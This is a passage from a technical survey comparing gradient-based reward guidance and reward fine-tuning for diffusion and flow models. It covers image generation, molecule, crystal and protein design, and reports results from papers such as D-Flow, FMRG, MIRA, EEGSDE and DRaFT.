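The clearest comparison with one-step guidance, which scores the clean-image estimate, uses classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft that Stable Diffusion rarely draws correctly. The table gives the change in FID relative to no guidance, so negative numbers are better:

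| Classes | One-step guidance | DOODL |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +6.1% | −3.2% |
| Dogs | +0.3% | −5.3% |
| Aircraft | +13.7% | −0.4% |

The gains were small, but one-step guidance made all three collections worse. With CLIP as the reward, DOODL scored about 3 percent higher than one-step guidance on two sets of difficult prompts, as measured by a different CLIP model. The hardest test was to take a particular dog from a photograph and draw it in a new setting. Most raters accepted 14 percent of DOODL's 96 images, compared with 1 percent for one-step guidance.

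For an aesthetic score, using the exact gradient made little difference to raters' preferences. They preferred DOODL's picture in 48 percent of 128 comparisons and the one-step picture in 45 percent. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic model mainly rewards vivid color and contrast, which a rough gradient can also increase. They also acknowledge that DOODL warps the content of pictures more often.

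### D-Flow and the pull toward the data

Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, optimize the initial noise of diffusion and flow models in the same way and offer a theory of why the images stay realistic. Write B = A_1 A_2 ⋯ A_T for the derivative of the final image with respect to the initial noise. A small step η along the noise gradient changes the image by

η B Bᵀ g.

Every factor in B contains the covariance of the possible clean images, so the reward gradient passes many times through the filter that one-step guidance applies once. In a direction where the data do not vary, only the factors σ_{t−1}/σ_t remain, and their product is σ_0/σ_T, which is zero. If the data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the sampler scales the noise by 1 and 0.1. B Bᵀ squares these factors, so equal reward gradients move the image 100 times less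 in the narrow direction.

The theory assumes Gaussian noising, a deterministic sampler and a perfectly trained network. It also describes only a single small step, so it gives little information about where a long optimization ends up. Ben-Hamu and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, the ODE is invertible, so every possible image, including unrealistic ones, has a starting noise that produces it. The optimization moves slowly in the narrow direction, but it will still cover the distance given enough steps.

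Their optimizer, L-BFGS, may shorten it by estimating the curvature of the loss to speed up progress in slow directions. With a quadratic reward in the Gaussian example, a full Newton step, which L-BFGS approximates, would remove the hundredfold difference.

In practice, Ben-Hamu and colleagues limit the optimization. For image restoration with a known kind of damage, they stop at a preset accuracy. They also recommend a penalty on the length of the noise,

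‖x_T‖²/2 − (N − 1) log‖x_T‖,

which is lowest near the usual length √N (the paper prints it with the signs reversed). Explicit penalties helped only with noisy measurements and molecules. They decided against penalizing improbable images because their model rated a photograph with its center blanked out as more probable than the intact photograph.

Most experiments use checkpointing and only six velocity evaluations per run. Even so, generating a 128×128 ImageNet image usually takes 5 to 15 minutes on a V100 GPU, and large text-to-image and audio models take up to 40 minutes per sample.

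Differentiating through the whole sampling chain restores images more accurately than one-step guidance. Ben-Hamu and colleagues compared D-Flow with ΠGDM on filling in a missing center, doubling the resolution and removing blur, each with and without measurement noise. D-Flow did better on all four quality measures in all six settings. It also had a lower FID than all three competing methods in four of the six. In music restoration, D-Flow did better on realism than the one method it was compared with.

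Molecules are a harder test because the property predictor can be wrong. D-Flow reduced the error in polarizability to 1.39, compared with 2.37 for the best model trained for that purpose. But the same predictor was used in the loss and to measure the error, and guidance lowered the share of stable molecules from 72 percent to about 59 percent. Ben-Hamu and colleagues found that the stable molecules had errors as low as the unstable ones. Still, the drop in stability shows that differentiating through the chain did not keep all samples realistic.

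### Replacing the chain with a learned jump

A flow map is a network trained to jump from any point on the sampler's path to any later point in one evaluation. A jump to the end gives a finished image, and its gradient passes through one network run instead of fifty. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Guide Your Flow*, build flow map reward guidance (FMRG) on this:

1. Jump from the current state to the next noise level.
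2. From there, jump to the clean end and score the resulting image.
3. Backpropagate through that second jump and move the noisy state along the gradient, once or several times.
4. Continue from the corrected state.

Unlike DOODL and D-Flow, FMRG corrects the image during a single run. Huang and colleagues derive the correction from a control problem. Add a push u_t to the sampler's velocity and minimize

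∫ ‖u_t‖²/(2λ) dt − r(x_0).

The best push at each moment is λ times the gradient of the final reward, where the final image includes the effect of all later pushes. Nobody knows those pushes in advance, so FMRG estimates the final image with the unguided jump instead. For small λ, the resulting error is proportional to λ². Replacing the jump with one straight step along the velocity gives the clean-image estimate x_t − t v. DPS uses this estimate, so it is the crudest version of the method.

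Huang and colleagues tested FMRG with a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev and a combination of preference models as the reward. GenEval relies on object detectors, so it is independent of that reward:

| Method | Network evaluations | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Flow map, no guidance | 8 | 0.668 |
| Best of several unguided images | 128 | 0.758 |
| ReNO, which optimizes only the initial noise | 58 | 0.716 |
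| FMTT, which steers many candidates | 1,400 | 0.771 |
| FMRG without the jump's Jacobian | 100 | 0.766 |
| FMRG | 20 | 0.770 |
| FMRG | 100 | 0.800 |

FMRG matches FMTT with 20 evaluations, a seventieth as many. These counts appear to omit backward passes. Including them would raise FMRG's total to the equivalent of about 60 evaluations, still less than half of what best-of-n uses for a slightly lower score. FMRG requires a trained flow map and about 48 GB of memory for 512×512 images.

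Image restoration is a fairer test of the jump against the one-step estimate, because FlowChef and the similar FlowDPS also leave out the Jacobian. FMRG without the Jacobian had a lower FID than both in five of six settings. For removing motion blur from pictures of dogs, its FID was 23.1, compared with 36.8 for FlowDPS. The exception was enlarging faces, where FlowDPS was slightly ahead. The DPS baseline was probably working poorly, because it did far worse than FlowChef in nearly every setting even though FlowChef is the cruder approximation.

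### Reward hacking with an exact gradient

If reward hacking came only from scoring a poor prediction, an exact end-point gradient would prevent it. The running example, with N(0, 1) data and reward −(x − 1)², shows that it does not. The deterministic sampler simply returns its initial noise here, x_0 = x_T, so the end-point gradient is easy to compute exactly. Optimizing the noise until it stops changing moves every sample to 1. Huang and colleagues' formulas for Gaussian data give the other rows:

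| λ = 1 | Mean | Variance | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tilted distribution | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.44 |
| Exact solution of the control problem | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 1.24 |
| FMRG | 0.96 | 0.002 | −0.004 | 3.10 |
| Initial noise optimized to the end | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Rescaling λ does not remove the discrepancy, even though the control problem and the tilted distribution use different scales for it. Both the exact control and FMRG turn an unguided sample x into 1 + k(x − 1), and λ only determines k. No single k gives both the correct mean of 2/3 and the correct variance of 1/3, since k = 1/3 matches the mean but gives a variance of 1/9, and k = 0.58 matches the variance but gives a mean of 0.42. Dandapanthula and Boffi also find that FMRG behaves much like the plug-in estimate.

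Huang and colleagues recommend early stopping, which guides only the noisiest part of sampling and completes the rest without guidance. In the Gaussian example, early stopping raises k, so it has the same effect as a smaller λ. On images, guiding only the first quarter of the path improved GenEval at every budget, while guiding all of it produced visible artifacts. *Diamond Maps* (2026) reports less reward hacking with networks that make random jumps, as measured by a held-out reward.

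An exact end-point gradient can be less informative than the one-step estimate. In the example of portraits facing left (−1) or right (+1), the sampler turns every positive initial noise into +1 and every negative one into −1. A small change in the noise does not change the portrait, so the gradient is zero. The one-step estimate varies smoothly between −1 and +1 at high noise, so its gradient can push the sample toward one side, though not always the correct one.

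### MIRA

Zhai and colleagues demonstrate reward hacking with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which uses gradients from the finished image to adjust the noise at all 100 sampling steps. When the reward was darkness and the prompt asked for a white cat, DNO produced an almost black picture without the cat. A penalty that keeps the optimized noise statistically similar to ordinary noise did not prevent this. They argue that such penalties cannot prevent reward hacking on their own, because a small change in the noise can greatly change the image.

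Their method, MIRA, therefore tries to constrain the images. Let z be the original noise, z' the optimized noise, s the score and w_t weights from the noise schedule. MIRA minimizes

−r(x_0) + β Σ_t w_t ( ‖s(x_t | z)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z')‖² ).

Zhai and colleagues derive the sum as an approximate upper bound on the KL divergence between the images from z' and those from z, but it is a poor measure of that divergence. The program computes the first term once, from the original run, so during optimization the penalty only increases the score's norm along the new path. The penalty doesn't include a comparison with the original image, and it can become negative, which a divergence cannot. When every step's noise is fixed, each z' gives exactly one image, so the true divergence is infinite if the image changes at all.

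The penalty nevertheless kept images close to the model's usual output. On CMMD, a measure of distance between image collections, MIRA was at 0.063 from ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and DNO at 0.281. The table covers 45 animal prompts, with each reward optimized separately. The CLIPScore column is for images optimized for the aesthetic score:

| Method | Minutes per image | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Brightness |
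|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.04 | 5.37 | not reported | 0.278 | −0.12 |
| Best of 50 | 1.64 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 0.321 | 0.11 |
| DNO | 5 | 9.04 | 23.0 | 0.287 | 0.95 |
| MIRA | 5 | 5.65 | 26.0 | 0.285 | 0.81 |

In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80 percent of the time when the reward was an aesthetic score. On the larger model SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, they preferred MIRA's 56 percent of the time. These results show that people dislike what DNO does to the pictures, but not that MIRA's penalty is the best remedy. MIRA achieved less than 10 percent of DNO's gain in aesthetic score, so the natural comparison is with DNO stopped at the same score, which Zhai and colleagues do not report.

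Best-of-50 competes well with MIRA on ordinary preferences, reaching higher aesthetic and HPSv2 scores in a third of the time and with 2.6 GB of memory instead of 9.0 GB. When Zhai and colleagues gave both methods equal time, GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose MIRA's aesthetic images for only 24 of the 45 prompts. For brightness, which the diffusion model rarely produces by chance, GPT-4o chose MIRA's images for 37 of the 45.

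## Property predictors for molecules and proteins

Chemists and biologists use reward guidance to design molecules, crystals and proteins with a chosen property, such as tight binding to a protein involved in a disease. The reward is usually a network that predicts the property from the structure, because laboratory measurements take time and have no gradient. Guidance differs from the image case because a molecule is still the same molecule when rotated, and because atom types and amino acids are discrete. The results are easier to check than images, since researchers can test a design with quantum-chemistry software, docking programs and laboratory assays instead of relying on the network that guided it.

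### A push that turns with the molecule

*Equivariant Energy-Guided SDE for Inverse Molecular Design* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adapted classifier guidance to three-dimensional molecules. Its method, EEGSDE, describes a molecule by the coordinates and features of each atom, such as its element, and adds Gaussian noise to both. During sampling, an atom can therefore be partway between carbon and nitrogen, which allows the reward gradient to act on atom types as if they were continuous. The atom becomes a definite element only at the end.

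Guidance must also treat all orientations of a molecule alike. Let R be a rotation and suppose the reward gives a molecule and its rotated copy the same value, so that r(Rx) = r(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives Rᵀ∇r(Rx) = ∇r(x), and multiplying by R gives

∇r(Rx) = R∇r(x).

If the molecule rotates, the push on each atom rotates with it, a property called equivariance. The denoiser has the same property, and the starting noise has no preferred direction. Bao and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the guided sampler is equally likely to generate a molecule in any orientation.

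Their predictor meets the condition on r because it uses only the atoms' features and the distances between them. They also keep the molecule centered at the origin by subtracting the average push from the push on each atom. With this predictor the subtraction is only a safeguard, because moving the whole molecule doesn't change the distances between its atoms, so the pushes already add up to zero.

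### Aiming for a quantum property

To generate a molecule whose property has the value c, EEGSDE uses the reward r = −(g − c)², where g is the predictor's output for the noisy molecule. One step runs as follows:

1. Run the denoiser on the noisy molecule. By default the denoiser also takes c as an input.
2. Run the predictor on the same noisy molecule and compute the gradient of λr with respect to coordinates and features.
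3. Subtract the average push from the coordinate part.
4. Add the result to the score and take a random denoising step.

Bao and colleagues train the predictor on noisy molecules, so the gradient does not pass through the denoiser. They minimize its absolute error, so its ideal output is the median property of the clean molecules that could have produced the noisy one. Exact guidance instead needs the log of the average of exp(λr) over those molecules. If their property values form a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, this equals −λ(m − c)²/(1 + 2λv) plus a term that depends only on v. EEGSDE leaves out the denominator, as the plug-in estimate does, so its guidance is too strong while the property is still uncertain.

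The experiments use QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. Bao and colleagues trained the denoiser and the guiding predictor on one half of the training molecules. They trained a separate predictor on the other half and used it to measure the error of 10,000 generated molecules. They also computed the properties of 100 molecules with Gaussian, a quantum-chemistry program that uses no neural network. The table compares the denoiser that takes c as input with the same denoiser under the strongest guidance tested. HOMO and LUMO are the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals, and a molecule counts as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds.

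| Property | Error by second predictor, unguided | Guided | Error by quantum chemistry, unguided | Guided | Stable, unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment (debye) | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 80% | 79% |
| Polarizability (bohr³) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 1.85 | 79% | 81% |
| HOMO–LUMO gap (meV) | 671 | 487 | 775 | 532 | 82% | 77% |
| HOMO energy (meV) | 371 | 302 | 354 | 284 | 80% | 79% |
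| LUMO energy (meV) | 601 | 447 | 573 | 416 | 81% | 80% |

For all five properties, the relative improvement calculated with the quantum-chemistry program was at least as large as the one estimated by the second predictor. It would have been smaller if guidance had exploited errors that the two predictors share. A hundred molecules is a small sample, but the result is good evidence that the gain is real for small molecules close to the training data.

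Guidance reduced stability by at most five percentage points, much less than the drop from 72 to about 59 percent that Ben-Hamu and colleagues saw when they optimized the initial noise. Targeting two properties at once reduced stability slightly more than targeting one. Guiding toward both heat capacity and dipole moment lowered the share of stable molecules from 77 to 75 percent.

Much of the accuracy comes from giving the denoiser the target c as input. In a separate test on dipole moment, guidance with λ = 0.5 gave an error of 1.24 when the denoiser did not receive c. When it did, the error was 1.14 without guidance and 0.94 with guidance. Training a denoiser that takes c as input requires property labels for the training molecules, which training-free guidance is meant to avoid.

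### Training-free guidance on the same molecules

Lin and colleagues compared training-free methods on QM9, again using a second predictor trained on separate data. Their own method, TFG-Flow, moves the atoms with gradients but chooses atom types by weighting sampled molecules. The other training-free methods in the table treat atom types as continuous, like EEGSDE:

| Method | Dipole moment | Polarizability | HOMO–LUMO gap |
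|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled properties | 1.61 | 8.98 | 1,464 |
| Guess from the number of atoms | 1.05 | 3.86 | 866 |
| EEGSDE | 0.78 | 2.50 | 487 |
| DPS | 63.2 | 51,169 | 1,380 |
| TFG | 1.33 | 3.90 | 893 |
| TFG-Flow | 0.82 | 2.32 | 804 |

The first row is the error from assigning each molecule another molecule's property. DPS did far worse than this baseline on the first two properties, presumably because some of its samples were no longer recognizable as molecules and received absurd predictions. On all six properties tested, TFG, the strongest earlier training-free method overall, was less accurate than a guess based on the number of atoms. TFG-Flow beat that guess on five of the six. It came close to EEGSDE on dipole moment and beat it on polarizability, but its error for LUMO energy was 941 meV, about twice EEGSDE's.

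TFG-Flow's advantage over TFG probably comes from how it handles atom types, although the two methods also use different generators. A flow model trained with the target as input was no better than TFG-Flow on four of the six properties, so the generator alone probably doesn't explain the advantage. Strong guidance produced fewer chemically valid molecules and did not improve accuracy.

Guidance toward a given molecular structure worked poorly. The target was a fingerprint, a list of the chemical fragments a molecule contains. TFG-Flow raised the average similarity to the target from 0.16 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. EEGSDE reached 0.75, but its denoiser took the fingerprint as input and achieved 0.67 without guidance.

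### Docking scores

Drug designers often start from a pocket, a cavity in a protein where a small molecule could bind. Docking programs such as AutoDock Vina estimate binding strength from atom positions, and a more negative score means tighter predicted binding. *General Binding Affinity Guidance for Diffusion Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (Jian, Reidenbach and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict the Vina score and uses its gradient to guide two existing generators. The method, BADGER, applies the network to the predicted clean molecule and passes the gradient back to the noisy coordinates. Atom types still come from the denoiser's own probabilities, so guidance affects them only indirectly, when moving the atoms changes the denoiser's predictions.

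BADGER minimizes the squared difference between the predicted score and a target, which Jian and colleagues set to −16 for one generator and −40 for the other. Useful molecules score around −5 to −10, so sampling never reaches the target. With a target of −40, the squared loss multiplies the predictor's gradient by 68 at a score of −6 and by 64 at −8. In practice, BADGER therefore pushes the predicted score as low as it can.

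Jian and colleagues generated 100 molecules for each of 100 pockets. QED rates how closely a molecule resembles known drugs, and SA rates how easy it should be to synthesize. Higher is better for both:

| Molecules | Vina score as generated | Vina score after minimization | QED | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference ligands | −6.36 | −6.71 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| TargetDiff | −5.47 | −6.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
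| TargetDiff, guided by affinity | −7.70 | −8.33 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| TargetDiff, guided by affinity, QED and SA | −6.58 | −7.55 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| DecompDiff, pocket prior | −4.20 | −6.78 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| DecompDiff, guided by affinity | −6.72 | −8.44 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

"Minimization" moves the molecule to a nearby position with lower energy before scoring. It reduces the gain from guidance by about a quarter for TargetDiff and a third for DecompDiff, so part of the gain comes from better placement, which this routine calculation would also provide. The remaining gain suggests that the molecules themselves suit the pocket better. Docking scores tend to favor large molecules, but guidance could not improve the scores by adding atoms, because the sampler fixes the number of atoms before it starts.

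Guidance barely changed the drug-likeness (QED) of TargetDiff molecules, but the guided molecules look harder to make. Adding QED and synthetic accessibility (SA) to the reward prevented this and kept half of the gain in docking score. Jian and colleagues regard both measures as rough filters and give them less weight than affinity. Guidance also reduced steric clashes, where atoms of the molecule and the protein overlap. A pose without clashes can still be strained, meaning that the molecule has to bend into a higher-energy shape, which would weaken binding.

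A weakness of the main experiment is that Jian and colleagues trained the guiding network on the 100 test complexes, which contain the test pockets with molecules bound to them, as well as on the generator's training complexes. In a second experiment, on the PDBBind collection, they kept the test complexes out of training. Guidance then improved TargetDiff's average score by only 9 percent, from −5.90 to −6.44, compared with 41 percent in the main experiment. Classifier-free guidance, which gave the smaller gain in the main experiment, reached −8.13. The collections differ in other ways, but the PDBBind result is a better guide to performance on a new protein.

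Scoring the molecules with Vina itself can reveal errors in the network that approximates Vina, but not errors in Vina. Jian and colleagues found that Vina scores correlate with measured binding strengths across known complexes, but this correlation may be weaker among molecules generated to score well. They name the reliance on docking scores as their main limitation.

Lin and colleagues also tested TFG-Flow on protein pockets, with a predictor of docking score, QED and SA combined as the reward. All three scores improved modestly. The average docking score went from −7.01 to −7.65, while QED and SA rose by 0.02 and 0.03.

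### Crystals and an exact geometric reward

Some rewards are simple formulas that need no learned predictor. De Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation*, guided MatterGen, a pretrained generator of inorganic crystals, with geometric constraints. One constraint is the volume per atom, which is calculated from the crystal's repeating cell. Another is the coordination number, the average number of neighbors of one element around atoms of another, computed with a smooth count so that it has a gradient. They used Universal Guidance with three passes per noise level.

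A test on boron targeted a volume of 7.0 Å³ per atom, close to that of the densest known form. About 60 percent of guided structures came within 0.25 Å³ of the target, compared with about 20 percent without guidance. Two of the best resembled this dense form, whose 28-atom cell is too large for MatterGen to generate.

A crystal with the right geometry is useful only if it is also stable enough to exist. De Lambilly and colleagues therefore removed duplicates, known crystals and structures whose estimated energy was more than 0.2 eV per atom above that of the most stable known alternatives. The table shows three targets for the number of phosphorus atoms around each copper atom in compounds of copper, silicon and phosphorus. They generated 2,500 structures without guidance and just over 700 for each guided target:

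| Phosphorus neighbors wanted | Meet target, unguided | Guided | Pass energy filter, unguided | Guided | Meet target and pass all filters, unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.8% | 43.1% | 54% | 10% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 45.9% | 54% | 26% | 11.9% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 5.9% | 54% | 30% | 0.3% | 0% |

Guidance produced more structures with the requested geometry for every target, but it produced more usable crystals only when the target was four neighbors, a geometry already common in known compounds. Even for that target, unguided sampling would find more than three times as many usable crystals with the same amount of computation, because each guided structure takes 4.6 times as much computation as an unguided one.

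These results also test whether guidance draws from MatterGen's own distribution restricted to crystals with the requested geometry. If it did, the share of such crystals that pass the filters would stay roughly constant. For three neighbors, that share fell from 42 to 9 percent. For six neighbors, 7 of 40 passed without guidance and none of 42 passed with it. De Lambilly and colleagues suggest that guidance finds arrangements that satisfy the formula but lack the surrounding structure that makes the same geometry stable in real crystals.

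They checked whether the guided crystals were merely distorted versions of stable ones by relaxing a sample with density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method. About 96 percent changed in energy by less than 0.01 eV per atom, as in the unguided sample, so small distortions cannot explain the losses. The reward measured the geometry correctly, so errors in a learned predictor cannot explain them either. Adding a stability term to the reward may not help much, since MatterGen already favors low-energy crystals. When de Lambilly and colleagues used energy alone as the reward, the results were about the same as without guidance.

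### Protein structures and sequences

Protein designers can guide either the three-dimensional structure or the amino acid sequence. RFdiffusion, published in 2023 by David Baker's laboratory, generates backbone structures and accepts guiding potentials, which are formulas that score the backbone's coordinates, for example by counting contacts between two chains. The sampler adds the gradients of these potentials to its denoising steps. Chroma, from Generate Biomedicines, offers similar components called conditioners, which users can combine. Some impose a symmetry or hold part of the structure in place, while others follow the gradient of a classifier or of a measure of fit to a given shape.

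Laboratories make proteins from sequences, so a method that designs a structure needs a second model to find a sequence that folds into it. In *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2023) point out that such a sequence may not exist, and that the second model may miss it if it does. They instead apply guidance directly to sequences, for which there are also far more data than for structures.

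An amino acid cannot change by a small amount, so the gradient has to act on something continuous. DiGress, an earlier method for small molecules, takes the gradient with respect to the list of zeros and ones that encodes each type and uses it to raise or lower the probabilities of other types. This extrapolates from one type to another along a straight line, although the predictor was only ever meant to receive whole types. The method of Gruver and colleagues, called NOS, moves the denoiser's hidden state instead. This is the list of numbers inside the network from which it computes a probability for every amino acid at every position. Call the original hidden state h, the edited one h', and the predicted sequence distributions p_h and p_h'. NOS repeats the update

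h' ← h' + η∇[ r(h') − (1/λ) KL(p_h' ‖ p_h) ] + √(2ητ) ε,

where η is the step size, τ controls the added noise ε, and the gradient is with respect to h'. The sampler then draws the next sequence from the edited probabilities. A small push might raise the probability of one amino acid from 10 to 20 percent, and the draw turns it into a definite choice.

The update has the same form as the objective behind the reward-tilted distribution, applied to one denoising step. At the start h' equals h, so the divergence and its gradient are zero and only the reward affects the update. As the edited probabilities move away from the original ones, the penalty pulls them back. The property predictor shares its first layers with the denoiser and learns from corrupted sequences, so each new property requires training. In computer tests, NOS achieved better trade-offs than DiGress between the predicted property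 and the likelihood of the sequence.

Designers use a protein sequence's likelihood under a model of natural proteins as a rough test of whether cells can produce, or express, it. Cells can express all natural proteins, and a protein must be expressed before anyone can measure it. Gruver and colleagues found that two genetic algorithms, which mutate and select sequences without gradients, produced sequences whose likelihood fell rapidly as the predicted property rose. The predictor is also least reliable for sequences unlike its training data, so such a search can make only a few changes before it needs new measurements.

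### Antibodies in the laboratory

For antibodies, Gruver and colleagues built NOS into LaMBO-2, a cycle of design and measurement that starts from an existing antibody and limits the number of changes. LaMBO-2 also uses the gradient to help choose where to make changes, by finding the positions that affect the reward most. For the antibody hu4D5, these positions were concentrated in a loop that experts often select by hand.

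Several predictors are trained together, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. The reward is the expected improvement over the best designs so far, which can favor uncertain designs. Suppose two designs have a predicted score equal to the current best, but one is certain and the other is equally likely to be one point better or worse. The first has an expected improvement of zero and the second of half a point. Favoring uncertain designs makes sense here because the laboratory tests the designs and the results become training data for the next round. It would be a poor idea if the predicted score were the final test.

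Gruver and colleagues ran laboratory tests on antibodies designed this way for several therapeutic targets. They report that 99 percent of the antibodies expressed and 40 percent bound, and they describe the experiments as exploratory.

These measurements of real proteins are stronger evidence than any docking score. However, they do not show how much guidance contributed, because a working antibody often still expresses and binds after a few changes. Testing the same number of unguided changes to the same antibodies would show how much the gradient adds. A binding rate also counts weak binders along with strong ones, so it does not show how often a design improved on its starting antibody.

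## Gradient guidance compared with fine-tuning on the same reward

Reward fine-tuning uses the gradient of the reward to change the model's weights. Training takes hours or days of GPU time, but the fine-tuned model produces high-reward images at its ordinary speed, without running the reward model. Guidance requires no such training, but it computes new gradients for every image.

### Backpropagating the reward into the weights

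Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, introduced DRaFT, which maximizes E[r(x_0)], the average reward of finished images, over the model's weights. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and starting noise, and generate an image with 50 DDIM steps.
2. Score the finished image.
3. Backpropagate from the score through the last K sampling steps to the weights.
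4. Move the weights a little in the direction that raises the score.

DRaFT saves memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. Setting the correction to zero restores the original model.

With K = 50, the gradient passes through the whole sampling chain, as in DOODL, but shorter chains worked better. With HPSv2 as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.270 before training and the following after it:

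| K | 50 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 score | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.350 | 0.347 |

Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's length explodes as K grows. When K exceeds 30, the gradient is also nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K = 1. Limiting the gradient's length improved the K = 50 version but did not close the gap.

With K = 1, the last step is x_0 = (x_1 − σ_1 ε_θ(x_1, 1))/√ᾱ_1, so the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

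−(σ_1/√ᾱ_1) (∂ε_θ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇r(x_0).

DPS multiplies the reward gradient by the denoiser's derivative with respect to the noisy image, which filters out directions in which realistic images do not vary. DRaFT-1 uses the derivative with respect to the weights, so it lacks this filter. It is constrained instead by having to raise the reward for many images at once with one small set of weight changes.

DRaFT-1 trains only on the last step, but it changes the whole sampling process because the same weights are used at every noise level. When Clark and colleagues applied the trained correction only during the last few steps, the images changed little. Substantial changes required applying it for at least 10 to 20 steps.

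The variant DRaFT-LV adds a little noise to the finished image twice, denoises each copy and sums the reward gradients. It learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and reached 0.354. ReFL, an earlier method, stops sampling at a random late step. It scores the clean-image estimate, as training-free guidance does, but uses the gradient to update the model's weights. It reached 0.343. AlignProp, another early method, also backpropagates the reward through the sampling chain, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* groups it with DRaFT.

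### Fine-tuning toward the reward-tilted distribution

DRaFT and AlignProp have no KL term in their basic objective, which amounts to an infinite λ. In the running example, with N(0, 1) data and reward −(x − 1)², fully optimizing this objective would produce a model that always returns 1. Preventing this collapse requires some other measure, such as ending training early.

Adjoint matching, by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, keeps the KL term and aims for the reward-tilted distribution. It rests on a formula for the exact guidance term. Once the sampler has reached x_t, the finished image x_0 depends only on x_t and the noise still to come. Let J be the derivative of x_0 with respect to x_t with that noise held fixed. Differentiating log h_t gives

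∇log h_t(x_t) = E[exp(λ r(x_0)) λ Jᵀ∇r(x_0) | x_t] / E[exp(λ r(x_0)) | x_t].

This is an average of end-point gradients in which each completion counts in proportion to exp(λ r). A model that already samples the tilted distribution produces completions in exactly these proportions, so a plain average over its own completions gives the exact term. Adjoint matching trains toward this state:

1. Generate an image with the current model, using the memoryless noise schedule.
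2. Carry λ∇r(x_0) back along the path with the adjoint equation, using the pretrained model's Jacobians.
3. Train the network with squared error so that its change to the score at each x_t matches the gradient carried back to that point.

In the running example with λ = 1, averaging over the pretrained model's completions gives the plug-in estimate, 2√ᾱ_t(1 − √ᾱ_t x_t). Averaging over tilted completions gives the exact term, which is the plug-in estimate divided by 1 + 2σ_t². Adjoint matching thus trains the model to make the correction that training-free guidance leaves out. How well this works depends on the network's accuracy and on whether the model ever produces the high-reward images it should learn from.

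Clark and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to DRaFT, and compared it with two other remedies for overfitting, early stopping and multiplying the finished LoRA correction by a number below 1. They trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as a held-out reward. Scaling the correction worked best. The comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, however, because they computed it only at the last denoising step. The divergence between two random samplers adds up over all the steps, so their penalty left most steps unpenalized.

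### Guidance and fine-tuning on one generator

Clark and colleagues' closest guidance baseline is DOODL, which optimizes the starting noise for each image. With 20 updates, it took about 60 times as long as ordinary sampling and still scored below DRaFT-LV on HPSv2. The comparison covers only the reward that both methods optimized and leaves out methods such as DPS, which guide each step of a single run. Twenty updates may also have been too few for DOODL.

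The experiments in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* allow a closer comparison. They apply both guidance and fine-tuning to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and score the results on the DrawBench prompts. The stitched network estimates the final reward from a noisy latent. For fine-tuning, the sampler stops at a random noise level, and the estimate's gradient updates the weights from there. The table also includes DiffusionNFT, which learns from rewards without their gradients. ImageReward and PickScore are held-out rewards in every row:

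| Method | Reward optimized | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | none | 0.283 | 0.95 | 22.56 | – |
| DPS | HPSv2 | 0.335 | 0.96 | 23.02 | 53 s per image |
| Guidance, stitched network | HPSv2 | 0.348 | 1.22 | 23.03 | 17 s per image |
| DRaFT-1 | HPSv2 + CLIP | 0.308 | 0.89 | 22.65 | 128 GPU-hours |
| DRaFT-3 | HPSv2 + CLIP | 0.329 | 1.36 | 21.36 | 128 GPU-hours |
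| DRaFT-1, stitched network | HPSv2 + CLIP | 0.348 | 1.47 | 23.06 | 95 GPU-hours |
| DiffusionNFT | HPSv2 + CLIP | 0.347 | 1.50 | 22.98 | 192 GPU-hours |

With the stitched network, guidance and fine-tuning reach the same HPSv2 score and almost the same PickScore. Fine-tuning reaches a higher ImageReward, but this could be because the fine-tuned models also trained on a CLIP score. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and ImageReward partly depends on that fit. A fair test would use both rewards for guidance too.

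The mismatch also affects the comparison with plain DPS, which beats DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-3 on HPSv2. DPS optimized only HPSv2, while DRaFT optimized two rewards. DRaFT-3 raised ImageReward by 0.41 but lowered PickScore by 1.2, so one held-out reward is not enough to evaluate a method.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar result in the test described earlier. A trained guidance network matched the better of two fine-tuned models on PickScore, although the generators were related but not identical. Guidance through the clean-image estimate scored lower than the best fine-tuned model in both comparisons, on HPSv2 in the first and PickScore in the second.

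### What guidance achieves on a current model

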